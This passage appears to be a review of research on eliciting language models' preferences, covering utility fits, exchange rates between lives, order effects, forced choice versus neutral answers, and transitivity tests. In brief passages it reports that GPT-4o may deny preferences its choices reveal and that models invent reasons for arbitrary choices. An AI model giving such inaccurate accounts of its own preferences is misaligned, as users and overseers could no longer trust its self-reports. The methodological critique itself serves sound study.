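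They also built 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations led, with different probabilities, to a better or a worse ending. More capable models valued the starting situations in line with their likely endings. This pattern broke down when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. Skill at reasoning about probability may explain part of these results, but unconnected reactions would be unlikely to produce them.

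To search inside the models, the researchers used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They trained the probes to predict an outcome's mean and standard deviation from the activations produced when the model read that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so information about the ranking is present before the model compares anything. This doesn't establish that the model uses this information when choosing, because activations also carry information about how pleasant an outcome sounds or how many people it affects, and a probe could build a fairly accurate ranking from that. A stronger test would be to change the relevant activations and check whether the choices change with them.

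The last piece of evidence comes from open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance for a question with many possible answers. The ranking derived from single-letter answers therefore also helps predict free-text ones. However, these are still direct questions about preferences, and up to 40% of answers named a different option.

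### How robust the scale is

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, changed with superficial features of the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typos, and changed the capitalisation, punctuation and spacing. They also replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2", and placed the questions after long logs of software work. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly in every case, while randomly generated rankings did not.

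The method can also detect expected differences. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular politicians, the utilities from its answers as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump.

These results seem to conflict with the large effects of option order and numbering that Khan and colleagues found in GPT-4o. One reason is that the utilities come from answers averaged over both orders, which removes much of the position effect before the correlation is computed. Another is that a correlation across hundreds of very different outcomes depends mostly on the large gaps between them. The asteroid will rank near the bottom under almost any wording, and two outcomes close together can swap places without changing the correlation much. The checks support the overall shape of the scale, but a claim about two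 particular outcomes needs a check on those outcomes. The software logs changed only the text before the question, so they do not show what a model would choose while doing another task.

### From utilities to exchange rates

The most widely quoted results concern exchange rates. An exchange rate is the amount of one good that a fitted utility model treats as equal to a given amount of another. To estimate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes that combined a number with a good, such as a number of lives in a particular country. They then fitted a curve to the utilities for each good:

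U(N) = a ln N + b

N is the quantity and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 1 is zero, b is the utility of a single unit. The slope a describes how fast utility rises with quantity. Each tenfold increase in N adds a × ln 10, or about 2.3a, to the utility.

Two quantities are equivalent when their utilities are equal. If goods 1 and 2 have the same slope, this means that a ln N₁ + b₁ = a ln N₂ + b₂. Rearranging gives:

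N₂ / N₁ = e^((b₁ − b₂) / a)

With a slope of 0.5, a tenfold increase in lives adds 1.15 to the utility. So if one life in Japan has a utility 1.15 higher than one life in the United States, it takes about ten lives in the United States to match it, because e^(1.15/0.5) is about 10. The ratio grows exponentially with the gap in utility, so even a gap of 1.15, which is moderate on a scale from roughly −3 to 3, produces a large ratio.

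The ratio depends on the slope as much as on the gap. The same gap of 1.15 gives a ratio of about 3 to 1 if the slope is 1, and about 100 to 1 if the slope is 0.25. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives therefore appears to value some lives far more than others. With a slope of 0.1, a gap of only 0.23 is enough for a ratio of 10 to 1. If both standard deviations are 0.6, a model with that gap chooses one group over the other 61% of the time when the numbers are equal. Few people would describe such a mild preference as valuing one life as much as ten.

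If the slopes differ, the exchange rate between two goods changes with quantity. Suppose good 1 has a slope of 0.5 and b = 1, while good 2 has a slope of 0.4 and b = 0. One unit of good 1 is then worth about 12 units of good 2, but 100 units of good 1 are worth about 3,850, or about 39 each. The researchers combined comparisons in both directions into one figure per pair of goods, which hides any such change.

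The researchers reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also reported that it valued American lives below Chinese lives and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives. They added that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

If the figure for Japan is taken literally, GPT-4o would be about equally likely to choose ten American lives or one Japanese life. The model could choose this way without holding any view about the relative worth of nationalities. It could ignore the numbers much of the time and lean towards one country when forced to pick. The same ratio could come from a strong lean or a weak response to the numbers, so an exchange rate is much more informative when reported with the slope and the raw choices.

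The ratios are also less precise than the close-fitting curves make them look. The researchers dropped any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. At that limit, a curve typically misses by 0.22 in utility, which at a slope of 0.5 is a factor of about 1.6 in quantity. Small changes in utility between versions of a prompt can also change the ratios a lot. If utilities have a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and two versions of a prompt produce utilities with a correlation of 0.95, the gap between two outcomes typically changes by about 0.45. At a slope of 0.5, that is enough to turn a ratio of ten to one into four to one or 24 to one. A correlation of 0.95 would count as excellent in a robustness check, and the direction of the preference would probably stay the same, but the headline ratio would still be unreliable.

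*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a 2026 study that repeated the elicitation, describes a useful check on whether a model assigns higher utility to saving more members of the same religion, country or animal species. If a model failed this check, neither its slope nor an exchange rate for it would be meaningful.

A model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about how much more one is worth than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by asking six models how many dollars a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model says the user would pay at most 300 dollars for one flight and 380 for another, it should also say that the second could cost 80 dollars more than the first before the user became indifferent between them. An answer of 30 dollars would still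 rank the second flight higher, but it would contradict the amounts the model gave earlier.

Ford and colleagues found large disagreements, particularly between the two ways of asking, that persisted after averaging repeated answers. No single set of dollar values could reproduce the answers. The models were judging another person's preferences in dollars, so this is only indirect evidence about trades between lives. It does show that researchers need to test magnitudes separately.

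### What averaging can hide

A utility model can fit well on average even if the choices behind the average do not follow one ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Do large language models rank moral values?* by checking transitivity before and after averaging. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence situations and asked which was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. The seven principles make 21 pairs. They built six sets of these pairs at different levels of severity and presented each set in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

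The experiment used the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first word, rather than sampled answers. The more probable choices fitted a single ranking of the principles in 36 of the 60 sets, but the model followed that ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the situations changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked harm to physical well-being as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

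Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models now had transitive rankings, and these were nearly the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those models, the averaged ranking didn't match the results from any individual set. The researchers call this an aggregation artifact, meaning a pattern that the averaging created.

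Whether averaging creates or reveals the pattern depends on what varies between the sets. Suppose a model judges theft worse than lying 95% of the time when theft comes first and 35% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 65%. If the model's answers combine a steady lean against theft with a preference for whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders isolates the lean. But a person who asks once, with theft second, will probably be told that lying is worse.

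The comparison across severity levels is harder to interpret. Each level used different situations, and a sensible judge could rank a severe betrayal above a minor injury and a minor betrayal below it. People had also rated the physical harms as more severe than the acts of disloyalty at every level, so the averaged ranking may reflect severity more than principle. The 60% figure is more impressive than it looks, because one reversed pair can spoil a ranking of seven items and a model choosing at random would produce a perfect ranking in only about 0.24% of sets. The models' choices had considerable structure, but in most models that structure changed with the order of presentation.

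A model may instead have several rankings and move between them. Suppose it follows the order A, B, C in a third of its answers, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Each ranking is consistent, but the combined answers form a cycle. Elections can produce the same paradox when voters disagree.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven open models. They used two kinds of value question (which of two jokes is funnier, and whom a runaway car should sacrifice) and two kinds of factual question (which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life). If one scale with equal noise on every item explained the choices, a model that picked x over y 80% of the time and y over z 70% of the time should pick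 x over z at least 80% of the time. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than sampling error could explain. They still broke it when the researchers held the wording and presentation order fixed.

This result counts against some utility models more than others. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* gives every item the same standard deviation, so its version always satisfies the rule. Mazeika and colleagues let the standard deviation differ between outcomes, so their version can break it. With means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 3, the best outcome would beat the middle one 99% of the time and the middle one would beat the worst 63% of the time, but the best would beat the worst only 75% of the time. This more flexible version still cannot produce a true cycle in majority choices, because the outcome with the higher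 mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give one such cycle, involving an athlete, an executive and an old woman, but their main test does not measure how common these cycles are.

They also fitted a model that allows several rankings, each with its own weight, and it often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The researchers suggest that a language model resembles a parliament of perspectives inherited from the many people who wrote its training text. That reading is less certain because OLMo 3 7B also needed 4.9 rankings to compare the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. Its several rankings of cities probably reflect patchy knowledge or changing rules of thumb, and the same could be true of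 rankings in moral dilemmas. In simulations, the method also became less reliable at five rankings, which is close to the highest numbers reported.

### Testing the scale with better and worse versions of an outcome

Predicting a model's choices between new pairs of familiar outcomes is easier than predicting its choices about new outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the harder case in *Incoherent Values?*. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it prefers A to B and the improved version to A, but chooses B over the improved version, its preferences contain a cycle.

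The researchers took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write three worse and three better versions of each. The original and its six variants, ordered from worst to best, formed a ladder. A ladder about receiving a generator, for example, might run from a poor-quality machine to an excellent one. People reviewed the ladders, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked that it could recover the intended order and looked for unrelated changes between steps. Of the 146 ladders, 100 passed.

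Ajayi and colleagues then tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two. When choosing between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers also compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, asking each question ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, which should never fall as the outcome improves. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and on average only 59.5% of them met this condition, which the researchers call strict monotonicity.

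A model could agree that one version of an outcome was better than another, yet choose the better version less often when each was paired with the same alternative. Unclear ladders are unlikely to explain this, because the models ranked the steps almost perfectly. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are.

The pass rate makes the problem look larger than it is, though, because one small dip fails a whole curve. The researchers give the example of a curve that rises except for a drop from 0.50 to 0.48. A curve has six steps, and if each step independently went the right way 92% of the time, only about 60% of curves would pass. The average result is therefore compatible with models that get the large majority of steps right.

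In a second test, the same researchers measured how well an outcome's step on its ladder predicts a model's choices. For each ladder, they fitted a simple formula to 80% of the comparisons, using the step and the identity of the outside statement to predict the model's choice, and tested it on the rest. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the probability that the formula gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the model picked the ladder outcome than to one in which it did not. The average AUC was 91.8%. It fell to 66.4% when they shuffled the step labels, which is still above 50% because models choose some outside statements more often than others. An outcome's position on its ladder therefore predicts a great deal about a model's choices, even in models that fail many of the strict tests.

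Strict monotonicity can also be too weak a test, because a completely flat curve passes. A flat curve is sometimes the right result, since even the worst version of a very good outcome may beat a trivial alternative, but it provides no evidence that the model distinguished the better versions from the worse ones. The table compares the share of curves that never fall with the share that show a statistically significant rise, for the six models the researchers tested both ways.

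| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Significant rise, reasoning off | Significant rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
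| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate for strict monotonicity of all 16 configurations (80.1%) and the lowest share of significantly rising curves (58.0%), so at least 22% of its curves passed without rising significantly. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed the opposite pattern, with at least 61% of its curves rising significantly overall but dipping somewhere. Ranking these two models by strict monotonicity alone would count a lack of response to the ladder as coherence.

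The lowest score, 10.1%, has a similar problem. It belongs to a baseline version of GLM-4.5 without the later training that makes a model an assistant. The researchers scored this version from its word probabilities, which almost never tie exactly, so a nearly flat stretch of curve is likely to contain a tiny fall. These tiny falls are the likelier explanation for the low score, because 87.4% of the model's curves showed a significant rise. The researchers' supplement instead suggests that the model's preferences ran strongly in the wrong direction.

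Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models, most in GPT-5.4 Nano, and lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. It also reduced the share of significantly rising curves in all six, so some of the improvement in pass rates may come from flatter curves. But predictions on unseen comparisons also improved in all six models, which suggests that their choices did become more orderly. This matters for the original utilities because Mazeika and colleagues asked for an immediate "A" or "B".

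Results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues propose that models inherit real moral disagreement about religion and personal freedom from their training text. The data are thin for such a conclusion, since only four ladders covered life and species, three personal freedom, and one religion.

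The ladders mostly do not test exchange rates, because the researchers deliberately varied the quality of outcomes and excluded those that differed only in a quantity, such as a sum of money. A model could respond poorly to small differences in the quality of a generator and still respond sensibly to the number of lives at stake, or the reverse.

The two studies disagree about the effect of scale. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence rose with capability, but in the ladder experiment GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, passed slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make their preferences more consistent, though they did not test this. Both findings could be right, because the earlier trend included very weak models,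 some with fewer than two billion parameters, and came from comparisons between widely different outcomes. Capability may help a model rank such outcomes roughly without making it reliable about small improvements.

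## Whether an answer is a preference when indifference was not allowed

A utility model places every outcome on its scale, even if the language model had no preference between some of them. A language model that must answer "A" or "B" may be indifferent, may not know which option is better, may treat the answer as depending on facts the question leaves out, or may be inclined to refuse the comparison. In each case it still produces a letter, and the fitting program treats that letter as a choice.

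Suppose researchers make a model choose between two patients from different countries, and it picks the patient from country X 58% of the time, whichever patient comes first. Counterbalancing the order won't change that figure. If similarly small leans are consistent with one another across a dozen countries, the researchers can rank all the nationalities. But the model might have answered "no preference" every time if the prompt had allowed it.

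Refusals can disappear during scoring. Some researchers read the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly and rescale them to add up to 100%. If a model gives "A" 2%, "B" 1% and the opening words of a refusal 97%, the rescaled figures show a 67% preference for "A". Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, guarded against this when they asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. They measured how much of each model's output fell on the permitted letters. It was at least 96% for ten of the models, but only about 76% for Llama 3.1 70B. (Some of the rest may have been formatting symbols rather than refusals.)

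### Comparing lives with and without a midpoint

Khan and colleagues tested whether the missing neutral option explained GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, using the 11 countries from the exchange-rate analysis in *Utility Engineering*. One version of the question used a five-point scale from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", with "no preference" in the middle. The other used a four-point scale without the midpoint. They asked about every pair of countries in both orders, three times each, for a total of 330 answers per scale. They then converted the answers to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country.

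On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. On the four-point scale, the scores formed a hierarchy.

The countries themselves must have affected GPT-4o's answers, because order effects cannot explain the hierarchy. If GPT-4o had always answered "somewhat prefer Option A", each country would have scored two thirds when listed first and one third when listed second, for an average of 0.50. But the scores show little about how strong the preferences were, because "somewhat prefer" was the weakest answer available. A model with very faint but consistent preferences among the 11 countries would produce scores spaced evenly from 0.67 down to 0.33 if it always gave that answer.

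Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not re-estimate the ratio of ten American lives to one Japanese life. They averaged ratings, whereas *Utility Engineering* derived exchange rates from fitted curves, so they reproduced only the broad finding of unequal values. Their questions also always compared one life with one life. Anyone who values lives equally should answer "no preference" to such a question, and that answer leaves open how GPT-4o would have answered if asked about ten lives against one.

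### Always picking "A" as a sign of indifference

Mazeika and colleagues accept that models are sometimes indifferent, but argue that their method already allows for it. They looked at a few random pairs on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no clear favourite. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers propose that a model with no neutral option expresses indifference by choosing the same letter in both orders. Averaging over the two orders then gives each outcome a score of 0.5, which is how a utility model represents a tie.

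Their main example is GPT-4o's choice between money and a car. The table works out the averaged score at each amount.

| Amount of money | Choice when the money is "A" | Choice when the car is "A" | Averaged score for the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | Car | Car | 0 |
| 3,000 dollars | Money | Car | 0.5 |
| 10,000 dollars | Money | Money | 1 |

The score rises with the amount, as it should for a chooser who values money, and the order effect appears only at the middle amount.

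Mazeika and colleagues also compared utility models fitted with and without averaging. Across a wide range of language models, averaging gave markedly better predictions of held-out choices. The researchers call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned way of indicating neutrality. The result does show that the habit of choosing a particular letter carries little information about what a model values, but not that the habit expresses indifference. If a model favoured "A" for some unrelated reason, that would distort the unaveraged data in the same way, and averaging would improve the predictions just as much.

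Buchanan and Foster provide cleaner evidence, because in 170 of their questions options A and B were the same portfolio, so indifference was the only sensible attitude. They scored each model on how equally it treated the two labels, with 1 as the ideal. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, meaning they strongly favoured one label. Yet the models' choices between different portfolios rarely formed cycles once the researchers corrected for position. So models do choose by letter when the options are identical, but they can still make orderly choices when the options differ.

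A model that falls back on a letter may still have a weak preference between the outcomes. Let d be the model's preference for outcome x, measured in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing x divided by the probability of choosing the other outcome), and let b be its bias towards the letter "A", in the same units. The model chooses x with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + b))) when x is option A, and 1 / (1 + e^(−(d − b))) when x is option B. If d is 0, the two probabilities average 0.5, as Mazeika and colleagues intend. If d is 1 and b is 3, the probabilities are 98% and 12%, which average 55%, whereas without the letter bias the model would choose x 73% of the time.

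*OSCAR* (2026), a paper on AI systems that judge pairs of responses, derives the general result that averaging over both orders removes the directional bias but makes real preferences look weaker than they are. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities avoids the problem. In the example, the log-odds of 4 and −2 average to 1, which is the true lead. Buchanan and Foster corrected for position this way. The method needs access to the model's probabilities or many repeated answers, because ten draws cannot distinguish 98% from 100%.

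In some tasks, an option's letter or position decides a large share of choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined experiments in which models chose between pairs of texts, such as film summaries. Across 27 runs, the order of the texts decided the choice on a median of 40% of items, and on 84% in the most extreme run. According to the paper, a chooser that always takes the first text scores 0.5 regardless of how the texts compare, so a score of 0.5 can hide a preference.

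Testing more amounts of money would help to show what GPT-4o's "A" meant. Someone who prefers more money to less can't be indifferent between a car and both 2,500 and 4,000 dollars. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders at every amount from 2,500 to 4,000, "A" would stand for a weak preference at most of those amounts. If it did so only very close to 3,000, that would fit real indifference much better. The three published amounts are too far apart to show which pattern holds.

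A forced choice may also reflect uncertainty. Models also favour particular letters or positions in multiple-choice exams, where one answer is correct and indifference makes no sense. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work that traces the effect to questions on which the model is unsure between its leading answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a related dispute over whether models favour the position or the letter itself. Whether an "A" comes from indifference, uncertainty or a weak preference may not matter for predicting choices, but it matters a great deal for the claim that a model values two things equally.

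### The public exchange over forced choices

After *Utility Engineering* appeared, Mazeika and several critics argued in public about what its forced choices show. One critic objected that a person asked such a question might reject its premise or want neither option, and pick a letter only because the instructions required one. The critic argued that this letter would have almost no connection to what the person would do in an emergency. Defenders of the paper replied that arbitrary picking would not produce such consistent choices, and that the statistical model already represents arbitrary picking as indifference. Critics granted that the choices might be consistent within the experiment but doubted they would stay consistent elsewhere.

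Another critic reran the experiments with the released code and asked what the models took the question to mean. In one test, GPT-4o mini leaned towards receiving 30 dollars over saving a stranger from a terminal illness, and explained that the money would benefit it directly. Nothing in the explanation suggested that the stranger would die as a result. The critic suspected that the model was comparing two pieces of good news instead of deciding whom to save. (Mazeika tried the same prompt and found that the model nearly always saved the life. When the critic tried again, the probabilities varied widely between identical requests.)

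The critic then rewrote the template so that each option stated what happened to both groups. For example, in one option 600 Christians were saved and 500 Muslims died, and in the other the Muslims were saved and the Christians died. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had much weaker preferences between religions and between nationalities, though the ratios were still not one to one. The critic concluded that changing the wording might leave the ranking the same but would change the size of the ratios.

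Mazeika replied that the original prompts were meant to compare the states of the world that a piece of news implies. Adding the fate of the other group changes those states, so the utilities could reasonably change too. That is a fair defence of the method, but it weakens the headline, because most readers will understand "values American lives below Japanese lives" as a claim about the lives themselves, not about everything else the news of a rescue might imply.

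Mazeika also reported that models tend to invent a reason when asked to explain an arbitrary choice. This is a reason not to rely on GPT-4o mini's explanation, and it makes a confident explanation poor evidence that a model had a preference. Mazeika added that exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering, and suggested that quick and considered answers may reflect different values.

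The two sides nearly agreed about order effects. The critic who had rerun the experiments accepted that a model choosing the same letter in both orders could plausibly be expressing neutrality. But this applies only to choices that become ties when averaged over the two orders. GPT-4o's hierarchy of nationalities consists of tendencies to favour one side that remain after averaging, and these became weaker when the prompt spelled out the consequences and when the models reasoned. Both changes give a model more to base its choice on, so the ten-to-one ratio is a poor estimate of how GPT-4o would choose after considering the question.

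### What a midpoint answer and a forced lean could mean

GPT-4o's "no preference" could be accurate, or it could be something the model learned to say. Developers train models to avoid taking sides on sensitive subjects, and the relative worth of nationalities is a very sensitive one. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, defends forced choices by arguing that training teaches models to feign neutrality and that requiring a choice gets around this. On this view, the four-point scale measured GPT-4o's underlying attitude, while the five-point scale measured what it had learned to say about equality.

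The 330 identical ratings fit this account. Sampling at temperature 1.0 would normally produce some variation, so the uniformity looks like the product of a rule. But a sincere egalitarian would follow the same rule and give the same answers. A developer trained the rule into the model, but that doesn't make it less real, since training also produced the lean.

The lean might be a weak but real tendency to favour some nationalities, or an artefact of having to answer. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, offer a way to see what such an artefact looks like. They asked models to choose on behalf of a described user, so they could stipulate that the user was indifferent. In one prompt, they stated whether the user liked or disliked risk and that the user had no consistent leaning in colour saturation. The model then had to choose the user a phone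 case in either vivid tangerine or muted pewter.

The user's attitude to risk affected the choice of colour, although it should not have. The researchers tested five open models on 477 variations of such questions. Changing the user's attitude to risk (or, in other questions, to time) moved the probabilities of the unrelated choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of the variations, depending on the model. These shifts almost disappeared when the prompt gave the user a definite taste in colour. The models had not misread the prompt. In 515 of 800 tests on a separate set of questions, a model correctly reported at least 90% of the time that the user had no preference, but still shifted its choices by more than 15 points.

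A model that has to choose for an indifferent person doesn't necessarily choose at random. It can follow loose associations, such as the one between taking risks and liking bright colours, which push its answers in a consistent direction. GPT-4o's hierarchy of countries could have a similar origin. If the model associates some countries with poverty or poor medical care, a rescue there may seem more urgent, without the model ranking the lives themselves. The phone-case experiment shows that consistent answers don't rule out indifference, but not that GPT-4o's hierarchy arose this way, because the models in the experiment were playing a described user and GPT-4o was answering as itself.

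Adding a neutral option is not a complete remedy. When Ren and colleagues tried it, the unwanted shifts remained large in some tests. A neutral option can also suppress real preferences along with false ones. In one model, OLMo-2-32B, it reduced the effect of the user's attitude to risk to between 13% and 29% of its former size on choices that *should* have depended on that attitude.

Models can also underuse such an option. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models selection problems with "none of the above" among the answers. No model chose it when a solution existed. When no solution existed, three models chose it 56% to 61% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it only 3%. Whether a model abstains also depends partly on format. *Off-Target Effects* found that moving the answer options in a test of social bias made a Korean model switch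 between abstaining and answering on 7.8% of items, although its overall rate of abstention barely changed.

Several further tests would help to interpret GPT-4o's answers:

- **Offer the midpoint with unequal numbers.** A model that values lives equally should save ten people over one, wherever they live. If GPT-4o still chose "no preference", the midpoint would be a way of declining the comparison. Philosophers use a similar test, the small-improvement argument, to separate equal value from a failure to compare: if two things are exactly equal, making one slightly better should settle the choice.
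- **Compare two people from the same country.** Any hierarchy that the four-point scale produced between identical options would have to be an artefact, and its size would give a baseline for the differences between countries.
- **State the facts that nationality might suggest.** The prompt could specify that both patients have the same age, income and access to care. A lean based on guesses about need should then shrink, whereas a lean based on nationality should remain.
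- **Repeat the forced choice with other wordings and scales.** A real tendency should put the countries in roughly the same order each time.

On the behavioural view of preference, an accurate description of GPT-4o has to say both that it is disposed to declare equality when the scale allows it and that it is disposed to favour some countries when the scale doesn't. Someone who knew only one of these facts would mispredict its answers to the other kind of question, so it may be a mistake to ask which scale shows its true preference.

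Forced answers matter in practice, even when the preference behind them is weak. If a hospital asked a model which of two equally suitable patients should get a kidney, and the model always broke ties in favour of one nationality, that group would get the kidney every time, even though the model had no strong view. But the hospital could also let the model report a tie and then draw lots, and a forced-choice experiment can't show whether the model would report one.

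### How leaving out neutral answers changes the results

Researchers who do offer neutral options have to decide how to score them. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* how much can depend on this decision. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, first in the abstract and then through 3,000 concrete dilemmas. A model might have to choose between reporting a lie and letting it continue in order to save a life, for example, and its choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action.

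The researchers ranked the values once from the abstract answers and once from the dilemmas. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. In some conditions the models had to pick a side, while in others they could also answer "equal" or "depends".

When the models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, they did so 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced-choice version of the same comparison would have recorded a winner every time.

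Mahajan and colleagues excluded the neutral answers and ranked the values by their win rates in the rest. For many models, these rankings matched the forced choices in the dilemmas more closely than rankings from forced abstract answers did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The researchers argue that forced abstract answers contain many arbitrary picks, and that allowing neutrality filters these out and leaves the stronger preferences. This is plausible, and it suggests that some of the apparent mismatch between what models say and what they choose comes from denying them a neutral option.

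Some of the increase in agreement may come from the change in wording rather than from the neutral options. The forced condition reproduced an earlier protocol, with questions such as which value is more important to uphold. The new questions were about which value should take priority when the two conflict, which is closer to the choice posed in a dilemma. Testing the new wording with and without the neutral options would separate the two effects.

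When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends" in the dilemmas, correlations fell to around zero or below for many of them. The scoring offers a simpler explanation for this than a contradiction between the models' choices and their stated values. Some models, including versions of Mistral 3 8B, gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. The comparison excluded any model that was neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model just under that limit would have had only about 30 decisive answers from which to rank 16 values. A ranking based on so few answers will be mostly noise, so it is unlikely to correlate with the model's stated values.

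The decisive answers are also not a random sample. A model that usually answers "depends" tends to choose an action only when the other is clearly worse, for example because it would cause obvious harm. Its choice then reflects the details of that dilemma more than any general priority of truthfulness over privacy. A model that answered "depends" to every abstract question and every dilemma would be perfectly consistent, but there would be no correlation to calculate.

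Excluding neutral answers can distort the abstract rankings too. Each value was compared with 15 others, in two orders and five wordings, for a total of 150 questions. Suppose truthfulness received 140 neutral answers and won 9 of the other 10, while privacy received 50 neutral answers and won 80 of the other 100. If neutral answers are excluded, truthfulness ranks higher, with a win rate of 90% against 80%. If each neutral answer counts as half a win, privacy ranks higher, with 70% against about 53%. The first ranking leaves out the model's usual response to questions about truthfulness, which was to decline to put it above the other value.

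Mahajan and colleagues say they excluded neutral answers because these would create many ties and undermine the rankings they wanted to compare. But if a model treats most of the values as equal, a ranking full of ties is the correct result. They acknowledge that their choice has consequences and recommend that future work model neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

Whether neutral answers are allowed also affects whether agreement appears to improve with capability. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, agreement correlated with capability (0.58) when neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract questions. There was no significant relationship when neutral answers were allowed throughout or not at all.

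Counting neutral answers as ties works for "equal" but not for "depends". "Equal" means that two values rank the same, whereas "depends" may mean that the model would put truthfulness first in a courtroom and kindness first at a deathbed. "Depends" is often the most sensible answer to the abstract questions, which give no details, but it is harder to interpret in a dilemma that does. The answer options in *Mind the Gap* also combined "it depends" with "cannot decide", so a conditional preference and uncertainty produced the same response.

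If a model answers "depends", a follow-up question could help show whether it has a conditional preference or is avoiding the question. Researchers can ask what the answer depends on, add that fact to the dilemma and ask again in a new conversation. A model with a conditional preference should now choose, and should choose the other way when the fact is reversed. A model that keeps answering "depends" however much detail it receives is probably avoiding the question.

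## How the surrounding task changes measured preferences

A model can give the same answer to every rewording of a question and still choose differently when the choice is part of a larger task. For example, a model might name Japan whenever someone asks whether Japan or Brazil has the more interesting culture, but write about Brazil when a user asks for a travel video script about the more interesting of the two. To test for this, researchers have to keep the choice the same and vary the deployment context.

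### An audit built on one kind of prompt

A study can be very large and still use a single context. In *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o mini between March and May 2025. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and the researchers separately instructed the model to pick one and reply with only its name. The questions covered 197 countries, as well as states, cities and neighbourhoods, and 311 points of comparison, from political stability to bread. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders. A place gained a point if it won both times, lost a point if it lost both times, and scored zero if the answers disagreed.

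Rich and Western countries tended to rank highly. France came first for both artistic people and bread. For where people are smarter, most African countries were in the lowest group and Chad came last. Kerche and colleagues concluded that such bias is "an intrinsic feature of generative AI", rooted in training data that over-represents English and the wealthier parts of the world. The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) presented the findings to the public in similarly broad terms.

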